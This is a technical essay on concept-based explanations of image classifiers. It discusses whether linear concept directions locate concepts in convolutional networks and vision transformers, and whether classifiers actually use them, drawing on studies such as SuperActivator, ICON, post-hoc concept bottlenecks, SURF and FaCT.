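On a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, the classifier predicted the same class from the rebuilt activations as from the originals in almost every case. The maps also looked right. For example, the map for "maple neck" repeatedly highlighted the neck of an electric guitar. The predictions agreed because this network averages its last feature maps before classifying, so small errors in the cells produce only a small error in the average. But large errors in different cells can also cancel out, so agreement on the class does not by itself show that the maps are accurate.

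Akash and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and even there the maps were doubtful. For most concepts, the map highlighted a ring around the lesion and left its interior dark, although dermatologists rely heavily on the interior. A ring is arguably correct for "irregular shape", since the outline shows the shape, but it is harder to defend for "fluid filled", whose map also highlighted the rim.

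### What attention does to position

In a vision transformer, each patch of the picture has its own list of activations, called a token, and attention layers let every token take in information from every other. In simplified form, token i changes like this:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V zⱼ

The attention weights αᵢⱼ determine how much token i takes from token j, and V is a learned matrix. No rule gives nearby patches more weight, so a token over the sky can hold information about a car at the bottom of the picture after a single layer. The original token zᵢ remains in the sum, so its position still has some meaning.

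Suppose network A's activations, (4, 0, 0, 0), are the four tokens' scores for "car", and at each layer every token attends equally to all four and adds their average to its own score. The scores become (5, 1, 1, 1), then (7, 3, 3, 3), then (11, 7, 7, 7). After three layers the mean has risen from 1 to 8, which may make the car easier to detect. But the empty patches now score 64% as high as the car's patch, so a map scaled by its maximum looks bright everywhere. Subtracting the lowest score would recover the car's location here because every token received the same amount, but it might not if attention were unequal.

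Something similar seems to happen in real networks. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) proposes that training on whole-image labels encourages transformers to spread class information across patches, because this helps recognition even though it makes each patch's representation less specific to its part of the image. In its measurements, class information matched the foreground less closely in deeper layers. This fits the proposal but doesn't establish that the training objective is the cause.

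Some information in a transformer isn't tied to any position in the image. Some transformers include register tokens, which are extra tokens that correspond to no patch and let the network store information about the whole image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, a family of transformers trained without labels, and found hundreds of directions that were active only on register tokens. These directions appeared to describe general properties of the scene. A linear probe could detect such a property, but a map over the patches would not show it.

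Kim, Han and Kwak give examples from a CLIP transformer, using directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they call "Despair", was strongest on an irrelevant patch of background, but they traced its activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the input picture. Another was active at seemingly arbitrary places, but tracing linked it to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. This suggests a more general direction for "three" than Sonthalia and colleagues found in many encoders, although three pictures are weak evidence.

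They also tested the tracing quantitatively by restoring patches to a blank canvas in order of importance and recording how quickly the feature's activation returned. Across layers, the order from tracing generally restored the activation faster than the order from the activations themselves. The token with the strongest activation is therefore often a poor guide to the pixels that caused it, even when the direction detects the concept well.

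### The same decomposition on a transformer

Akash and colleagues ran their method on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, with the same 500 classes and 25 concepts per class. The classes predicted from the rebuilt tokens matched the original predictions 98% of the time. But the maps spread over backgrounds and silhouettes. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. A few concepts that depend on colour or texture, such as a banana's "yellow peel", were still located correctly.

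The method took its initial locations from CLIP both here and in the convolutional experiments, so if those locations were the main problem, the convolutional maps should have been poor too. "Cold blooded" is hard to assign to any particular patch, but ears do have a location, and the map missed it.

The 98% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This transformer classifies from a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole picture, and the experiment left it unchanged. Akash and colleagues use this to explain why removing concepts from the patches hardly changed the prediction (a score of 0.02, compared with 0.90 for the ResNet-34). The unchanged token could also explain much of the agreement, because if it already contains the information needed to classify the image, the model will give the right class even when the patches are poorly rebuilt.

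Apart from attention, the method may also suit transformers badly because it allows no negative numbers in S or W. That works for activations after a ReLU, but patch tokens normally include negative values, which no sum of non-negative parts can reproduce. Akash and colleagues judged the maps by eye. Their experiment shows that this decomposition failed to locate parts in this transformer, but not that the patches contain no usable information about location.

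### A few tokens carry the reliable signal

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* tests both concept detection and location in transformers, using data with labelled regions. Its main images are 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, 4,503 pictures from Pascal and 3,578 from OpenSurfaces, which labels materials such as wood and glass. The vision models are CLIP ViT-L/14 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which answers questions about pictures. The study finds similar results for text.

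Most of a concept's tokens do not stand out clearly from those in pictures without it. On OpenSurfaces, only about 40% did, even at the best depth. The study calls the strongest tokens SuperActivators and uses them for detection. It judges that a picture contains the concept if any token's score exceeds a threshold. The table compares this rule with three alternatives for linear probes on the Llama model. The scores are F1, which is high only if a method finds most true cases and raises few false alarms.

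| Dataset | Strongest token | Mean of tokens | Class token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The gap between the first two columns has the same cause as in the small-star example, this time in real photographs. Averaging over the whole image dilutes a signal that is clear at a few positions. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded. A lower threshold included more of the object but also too much background.

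The study also offers an explanation of why a few tokens stand out. Consider an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, that looks for a concept and writes it back. If sᵢ is token i's score for the concept, an idealised version of such a head updates it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ), and λ and γ are positive numbers. High-scoring tokens thus attend mostly to other high-scoring tokens. Take 100 tokens with one score of 2, one of 1 and the rest 0, and set λ = γ = 1. After one update, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown by 57%, while the gap between the second token and the rest has grown by only 13%. If the head acts many times, the relative differences among the high scores eventually even out, but real networks have few enough layers that the strongest tokens can still stand out.

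Some causal evidence supports this account. The researchers found such heads for every concept in every model they tested. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing those heads shrank the gap between the strongest and typical tokens more than removing heads in random order did.

To locate a concept, the study compares heatmaps made with the usual global target, a concept vector learned from many pictures, and a local target, the average of the SuperActivators in the picture at hand. Nine attribution methods estimate how much each part of the picture contributes to the similarity between the picture's tokens and the target. For linear probes on Llama and COCO, the local target improved the F1 score against hand-drawn outlines for seven of the nine methods and left two unchanged. SHAP, which averages a part's contribution over many combinations of parts, improved most, from 0.49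 to 0.55. Across the six main image and text datasets, the local target did at least as well as the global one in 96% of the configurations.

Insertion and deletion scores also improved for every method tested. Part of that gain may be an artifact of the comparison, because a picture's tokens tend to resemble an average of some of those same tokens more than they resemble a vector learned elsewhere. The comparison with outlines is fairer, but both comparisons use only pictures that contain the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so neither measures how often the maps mark a concept that is absent.

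In the appendix, scoring each token along the global vector from a token-level linear probe gave an F1 of 0.65 on COCO with Llama, better than any of the nine attribution methods with either target. It also beat them on COCO and Pascal with CLIP. On OpenSurfaces it did clearly worse than the best attribution map (0.31 against 0.68 with Llama), so materials seem to be harder. These results show that attention does not always make a token's position a poor guide to a concept's location, and that a transformer can encode everyday objects at their own patches well enough for a simple linear map to beat more elaborate ones.

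### What has to be linearly encoded for a map to locate

A map that applies one direction in every cell can locate a concept only if that direction scores the cells containing the concept higher than the other cells *of the same picture*. Networks B and C show that high accuracy on whole pictures doesn't ensure this, and the small star shows that it isn't required.

It is easy to choose the wrong cells for comparison. Suppose a probe gives the four cells of a picture scores of (11, 7, 7, 7), with a car in the first cell, and gives every cell in pictures without cars a score of zero. Comparing the car's cell with cells from the carless pictures would show perfect separation, even though the probe also responds strongly to the three empty cells beside the car. The 40% figure for OpenSurfaces comes from this type of comparison, which the researchers chose because attention can carry the concept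 into neighbouring tokens. The figure measures how well the concept's tokens stand out from those in unrelated pictures, while the test against outlines measures location.

How well a map must separate a concept from the background depends on the map's purpose. A map can point to a car if its highest-scoring cell lies on the car. It can outline the car only if nearly all of the car's cells score above nearly all of the background cells, which the SuperActivator results suggest is much rarer. A fixed brightness scale requires even better separation, because the same threshold has to work in every picture.

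Maps that trace a score back to the pixels only require the direction to detect the concept somewhere in the layer's activations, even in a class token or on a patch of background, because the location comes from following the network's computation backwards. However, the tracing must also be accurate, and it can fail even when the score is right, as it did for the black squares of Brocki and Chung. Tracing is often the better choice for a transformer, but the results on COCO are a reason to try the plain map too.

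If an analyst has outlines of the concept, they can test location by picking random pairs of cells from the same image, one inside the concept and one outside, and counting how often the inside cell scores higher. Guessing would give 50%. Without outlines, the analyst can paste the object at several places in the same background and check whether the bright region follows it. Network A would pass this second test. In network B, the map would stay uniformly bright wherever the car was pasted, even though the image-level probe remained perfectly accurate.

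## Whether the classifier uses the concept that the map shows

A layer can linearly encode a concept, and the map can mark the right part of the picture, even if the prediction doesn't depend on the concept. Suppose a network has to tell zebras from tigers and lions, and one of its layers has two activations. The first, a₁, is 1 for striped animals and 0 for others. The second, a₂, is 1 for animals with a horse-like head and 0 for others. A zebra gives (1, 1), a tiger (1, 0) and a lion (0, 0), so the direction *v* = (1, 0) separates striped from unstriped animals perfectly. But the head alone is enough to recognise a zebra among these animals, so let the zebra score be s = 3a₂. Its gradient is (0, 3), whose dot product with *v* is zero. If we remove the zebra's stripes, its activations change from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but its score stays at 3. A plain brown horse also gives (0, 1), so the network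 would classify it as a zebra.

This calculation exposes the problem only if the direction is right. An analyst who uses zebras as the striped examples and lions as the negatives gets (1, 1) as the difference of means. A step along that vector raises the zebra score of every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 for a concept that has no effect on the zebra score.

Real networks can have many unused directions. The last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations after averaging, and the network computes 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of them. At least 1,048 independent directions in that layer therefore leave every class score unchanged. A direction can also matter for one class but not another. In the example, the network needs the stripes to tell tigers from lions, but not to recognize zebras.

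### Letter tags as a planted cue

We usually don't know whether a network uses a concept such as stripes, so we have nothing to check an attribution against. De Santis and colleagues addressed this by adding tags to photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size and position: a cyan "C" for cucumbers, a magenta "T" for taxis and a purple "Z" for zebras. They made five versions of the dataset, with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pictures, and trained a separate network with six convolutional layers on each.

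To find out what each network relied on, they showed it 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class: cucumbers with a "T", taxis with a "Z" and zebras with a "C". The object mattered more than the tag if the network still recognised the object, and less if its accuracy fell. They then computed Visual-TCAV's attributions for the objects and the tags on the same pictures, using the last convolutional layer.

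The more training pictures had tags, the less accurate the networks were on wrongly tagged ones. Accuracy fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis, so even a small share of tagged pictures taught them to rely on the "T". The attributions mostly followed this pattern. Those for the cucumber and the "T" closely matched the change in accuracy. The zebra's attribution fell along with the accuracy on zebras, while that of the "C" rose. Every network still classified taxis well except the one trained only on tagged pictures, where the taxi's attribution was nearly zero.

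TCAV scores matched the accuracy test only for the network trained without tags. For the other networks, the scores were high for both objects and tags, even where accuracy had dropped sharply. This is because TCAV counts only the sign of each effect. If a class score is 5a₁ + 0.1a₂, increasing either activation raises the class score in every picture. Both concepts then get a TCAV score of 1, although the first has fifty times the weight of the second.

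The accuracy test is misleading for the "Z" tag. The network trained only on tagged pictures labelled every picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. It mistook taxis with a "Z" for zebras, which looks like reliance on the "Z", but it would have made the same mistake without the tag. The attribution of nearly zero was therefore correct. The concept maps for the "Z" were dark too, so it is not an example of a readable but unused concept. The absence of two other tags favoured "zebra", and a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the picture.

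De Santis and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge from an explanation whether the object or the tag had mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM (a widely used saliency method) and 66% with integrated gradients. The comparison is uneven, because Visual-TCAV gave a separate map and number for each concept, while the saliency methods gave one heatmap for both.

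The tag experiment shows that Visual-TCAV's attributions can follow a known change in what a network relies on, and that TCAV scores can miss it. It can't show how accurate the attributions are as numbers, because the accuracy test shows only which of two cues matters more. The task was also easy, because a tag is compact and looks much the same in every picture. It therefore probably has a clear direction of its own, whereas a zebra's stripes always come with a zebra's shape. The networks were small, and they average their last feature maps before classifying, which leaves little computation after the layer where the method could go wrong. A method could pass this test and still fail on stripes in an early layer of a large network.

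### Judging all the concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) argues that probes and CAVs mislead because they examine one concept at a time. If a network relies on a patient's sex, every concept that correlates with sex will look important too. Separate scores also can't be compared across layers or show how much of a layer the tested concepts leave unexplained.

Their method instead divides up the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much the activations vary between pictures. Let H be a table with one row of activations per picture, and C a table with the labels of all the concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. ICON looks for weights *u* and *t*, both of length 1, that maximise

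Cov(H*u*, C*t*)

ICON finds the mixture of activations that varies most closely with some mixture of concepts. It subtracts this pair from the tables and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total. It then divides the variance of each mixture of activations among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight in the paired mixture of concepts gets all the variance it can explain, the next concept gets only what it adds to that, and so on. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

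For example, suppose one mixture of activations has a correlation of 0.8 with sex. Income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex but is otherwise unrelated to the activations, so its correlation with the mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. On its own, income appears to explain 0.4² = 16% of the mixture's variance. ICON accounts for sex first, which explains 64% of the variance, and income then explains none of the rest.

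The order matters when both concepts contribute. With correlations of 0.7 for sex, 0.6 for income and 0.5 between the two, sex gets 49% and income 8% if sex comes first. If income comes first, it gets 36% and sex 21%. No calculation on these data can determine which split is right. Rane and colleagues chose their order to avoid false alarms, so ICON can understate a concept when a stronger one accompanies it.

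They tested ICON on simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew to 8 to 12 times its original level, while the importance ICON assigned to them rose by at most a fifth. ICON's scores were also closer to the true importances than those of seven other methods in the two hidden layers they examined.

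Their experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows most clearly that a network can encode a concept without using it. They made versions of the training set with an artificial microscope lens added to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma pictures, and trained a VGG16 on each version. The early layers encoded the lens even in the network trained without it, because the lens was in the test pictures. That network had filtered the lens out by its last few layers. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, the lens kept a large share through to the output. A map from an early layer could therefore show the lens in both networks, although only the second had learned to use it.

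Rane and colleagues then tested the network trained without pictures of the lens on sets of pictures in which the lens was increasingly common among melanomas. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation between lens and melanoma and reached 12% of the total for all concepts and classes, although the network was the same throughout. The probe's score therefore depends on the choice of test pictures. The experiment doesn't prove that the lens had no effect, because an unfamiliar object might disturb the network's predictions even though the network can't have learned it as a shortcut.

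ICON also produced useful results on brain scans, where nobody knew the correct attributions in advance. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy dropped to 53%, close to chance. For another network, which estimated age, the linear probes ranked employment status highest after age, but ICON attributed almost none of the output to it. A separate statistical test, which accounted for age and other concepts, found no evidence that the estimates depended on employment status.

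A concept's share of a hidden layer's variance does not measure how much the classifier uses that concept. If 99 channels respond to stripes and one responds to the head, stripes account for most of the layer's variance even if the class score depends only on the head. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to the output and confirming the result with a separate test. ICON also assumes linear encoding, so a concept that the network encodes non-linearly ends up partly in the unexplained remainder.

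### Forcing the prediction through the concepts

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the problem because it computes a score for each named concept and predicts the class from these scores alone. The post-hoc version adds a layer of concept probes to an ordinary trained network and trains a new classifier on the probes' scores. Developers often cite the accuracy of the resulting model as a sign of success.

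In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as they used more random directions. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two activations, and we give two random scores the names "striped" and "furry":

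c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − 2a₂

The new classifier can recover the activations exactly, because a₁ = (2c₁ + c₂)/3 and a₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/3. If a class depends only on a₂, the classifier learns to subtract c₂ from c₁. The explanation then shows "striped" counting for the class and "furry" counting against it, which correctly describes how the classifier uses the scores but not how it uses stripes or fur. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random scores are almost certain to be enough to reproduce the original predictions. When m is much smaller than the number of activations, this takes only a modest number of meaningless concepts.

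They also measured the effect on the Elements pictures, whose true shapes, colours and textures they knew. Concept directions learned from visually different pictures were 98% accurate on pictures of that kind but only 77% accurate on the pictures the model had to classify. The trained classifier still reached 100% accuracy. When they replaced it with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, accuracy fell to 21%. With concept labels from an automatic object detector, it fell to 4%, while guessing gives about 3%. The trained classifiers had learned to compensate for the wrong concept scores, so the errors did not show in their accuracy.

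Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured how much each concept changes a bottleneck model's output. They compared a standard concept bottleneck model with their own CCW-Net, which adds a concept layer and a new output layer to a frozen classifier. They used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes. For each photograph, they set one concept at a time to "absent" and recorded how much the output changed. They then calculated what share of the total change came from concepts that the bird has.

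| Model | Concept accuracy | Effect through concepts labelled present | Effect through concepts labelled absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 99.6% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Standard bottleneck | 97.7% | 41.6% | 58.4% |

Both models predict the concepts almost perfectly, but more than half of the effect on the standard model's output comes from attributes that the bird lacks. A list of the attributes the model detected would therefore explain less than half of that effect.

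The gap between the models needs careful interpretation, though. CCW-Net represents an absent concept by a value close to zero, so setting that value to zero can hardly change anything, and the model's 91.3% follows largely from this design. Using absent attributes as evidence is also not always a fault, since the lack of a crest is a good reason to rule out a cardinal.

In the same study, Rountree and colleagues also trained a network to fly a simulated aircraft, using concepts such as "climb" and "dive". When they added 10% noise to the concept labels used in training, concept accuracy hardly changed, but the share of the effect that passed through the concepts present fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. The network's design was the same in both cases, so concept accuracy did not reflect a change in how the network used its concepts.

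These studies concern models rebuilt around concepts, not probes on ordinary classifiers. But the warning applies even more to ordinary classifiers, which don't have to use a probe's score at all.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

If an explanation accounts for a prediction, we should be able to compute the prediction from it. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this idea into a test called SURF. They apply it to methods that discover concepts without labels, where the explanation of each class consists of several directions and a number for the importance of each. If Pᵢₖ is the amount of class i's concept k in the activations and αᵢₖ is its importance, the rebuilt class score is

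ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ Pᵢₖ

SURF compares these scores with the network's own scores for every class, not just the predicted one. It also converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences. This error ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones.

The formula is a weighted sum, chosen for its simplicity. Some earlier tests rebuilt the activations and ran the network's own final layer on them, or trained a small network to turn concept amounts into predictions. Kumar and Ahuja object that a person reading the explanation can't do either, so we learn little from a good result about what the explanation conveys. A weighted sum is easier to follow. It is also how the final layer computes its scores, so the network's own final weights count as a perfect explanation in this test.

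A test of explanations can be checked by seeing whether it scores an explanation with random parts worse than a perfect one. Kumar and Ahuja tried this on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. SURF found no error when the explanation used the network's own weights. When the directions stayed the same but the importances were random, the probability error rose to 0.862, even though the rebuilt scores still picked the network's predicted class 97.5% of the time. One earlier test gave this half-random explanation a perfect score because it ignores the importances. Another, which trains a small network, found 97.6% agreement for a completely random explanation and 9% for the perfect one. The small network had probably learned to undo the random directions, as the classifiers of Schmalwasser and colleagues could.

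Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195. The version of multi-dimensional concept discovery by Grobrügge and colleagues agreed with the network's predicted class 99.7% of the time but had an error of 0.384. ICE, which splits activations into non-negative parts, agreed with it 98.9% of the time, with an error of 0.628. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network, even though several produce concepts that look convincing.

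That verdict partly reflects how strict SURF is. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class, but SURF also uses those concepts to compute the class's score on pictures of everything else. A method could therefore explain "zebra" well on pictures of zebras and still do badly. SURF also leaves out the remainder that multi-dimensional concept discovery adds to make its contributions complete, because a user can't interpret it. The results still show that agreement on the predicted class is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

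SURF can't check a map for stripes on its own, because nobody expects stripes alone to reproduce all the class scores. It also works only at the final layer, where the step from activations to class scores is linear.

### Building the classifier so that contributions are exact

Another option is to build a network whose class scores are sums of concept contributions in the first place. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this with a network of the same name, which combines two components. One is a type of layer called B-cos, in which a unit with weights *w* of length 1 computes

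f(x) = |cos(x, *w*)|^(B−1) × (*w* · x)

The cosine measures how well the input x matches the weights, and B is a fixed number that sets how strongly a poor match reduces the output. For a given input, the cosine factor is a number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The same holds for a stack of such layers, so a class score is a weighted sum of the activations in any earlier layer, with weights that depend on the picture.

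The other component is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. The later layers receive only this rewritten version, so they can't use anything that the concepts leave out. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. For example, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for one picture of a school bus. FaCT can also divide each concept's activation exactly among the pixels, so it doesn't need to enlarge a coarse grid to make a map.

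Contributions that sum exactly to the output don't show what the output would be without a concept. Take a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, all of it attributed to the first input. Setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input lowered the output by 1.2 even though its contribution was exactly zero.

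Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their concept contributions by deleting concepts from most to least important. The class score and accuracy fell faster than with other rankings, particularly in earlier layers. In practice, the contributions are therefore a good guide to the effect of removing the most important concepts.

FaCT's explanations are exact, but its accuracy on ImageNet was up to 3 percentage points lower than that of the same B-cos networks without the concept layer. More importantly, FaCT can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use, because it requires special layers throughout. Its dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 unnamed concepts. Volunteers found them much easier to interpret than single channels, and an automatic labelling method suggested fitting words for several, such as "jerseys". But an analyst interested in stripes can use FaCT only if one of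 the concepts, or a recognisable group of them, corresponds to stripes.

### Removing the concept

For an ordinary network, the most direct test of use is to take the concept away and see whether the prediction changes. De Santis and colleagues did this in the activations of four larger networks, for 49 pairs of a concept and a class. At each position s, they measured how far the activations F(s) extend along the concept vector *p*:

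α(s) = F(s) · *p* / ‖*p*‖²

They subtracted the average of this value over the negative examples and, where the result was positive, gradually removed that multiple of *p* from the activations. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the class score averaged 14.2 during the removal for the concepts with the highest attributions, compared with 18.4 and 18.9 for those ranked second and third. The averages followed the same order in the other networks. This confirms that vectors with high attributions matter to the class score, but not that they stand for the named concepts, because the removal uses the same vector as the attribution.

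Kumar and Ahuja consider such deletion tests too unreliable to use, partly because it is unclear how to delete a concept without affecting others. In the earlier example with brightness as a distractor, the concept moves the activations by (1, 0), brightness moves them by (1, 1), and the best probe has the weights (1, −1). A picture with the concept and no added brightness gives (1, 0). Removing its component along the probe's vector leaves (0.5, 0.5), which is what a brighter picture without the concept would give. A class score equal to the second activation rises by 0.5, so the concept appears to matter although the score depends only on brightness. Removing the component along the difference of means, (1, 0), would correctly give (0, 0) here.

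Their other objection is that deletion can produce activations unlike those of any real picture, and the network may behave unpredictably on them. Suppose every cloth in the training pictures is either striped, with activations (1, 0), or dotted, with activations (0, 1). A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), which is zero for every real picture. Deleting the stripes gives (0, 0), and the unit's output rises to 1. Any class score that depends on this unit then changes, even though the unit has never influenced a real prediction. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an earlier attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

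Masking a region of the picture has the same weakness, since a grey patch is also unusual. Filling the region with plausible background helps, but both methods remove everything in the region. Covering a zebra's stripes also covers its body, so a lower score doesn't show that the stripes mattered.

Interventions are still useful if the analyst adds controls for these problems. An analyst can remove a random vector of the same length and check that the class score changes less than it does when the concept's component is removed. They can also set the concept's component to its value in a real picture without the concept, instead of deleting it, which keeps at least that component within its normal range. Retraining on balanced data, as Rane and colleagues did for binge drinking, avoids unnatural inputs, but it produces a new network and so gives only indirect evidence about the old one.

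Changing the concept in the picture itself usually gives more convincing evidence. The test with wrongly tagged photographs did this, and most of the networks had seen both the tags and the objects in training. For stripes, the analyst could edit a photograph of a zebra to make its coat plain and leave everything else the same. If the zebra score hardly changes, the network doesn't need the stripes in that picture, even if the map shows them clearly. If the score drops, and removing the stripes direction from the original photograph's activations lowers it by a similar amount, that is good evidence that the network uses stripes through the direction used to make the map.
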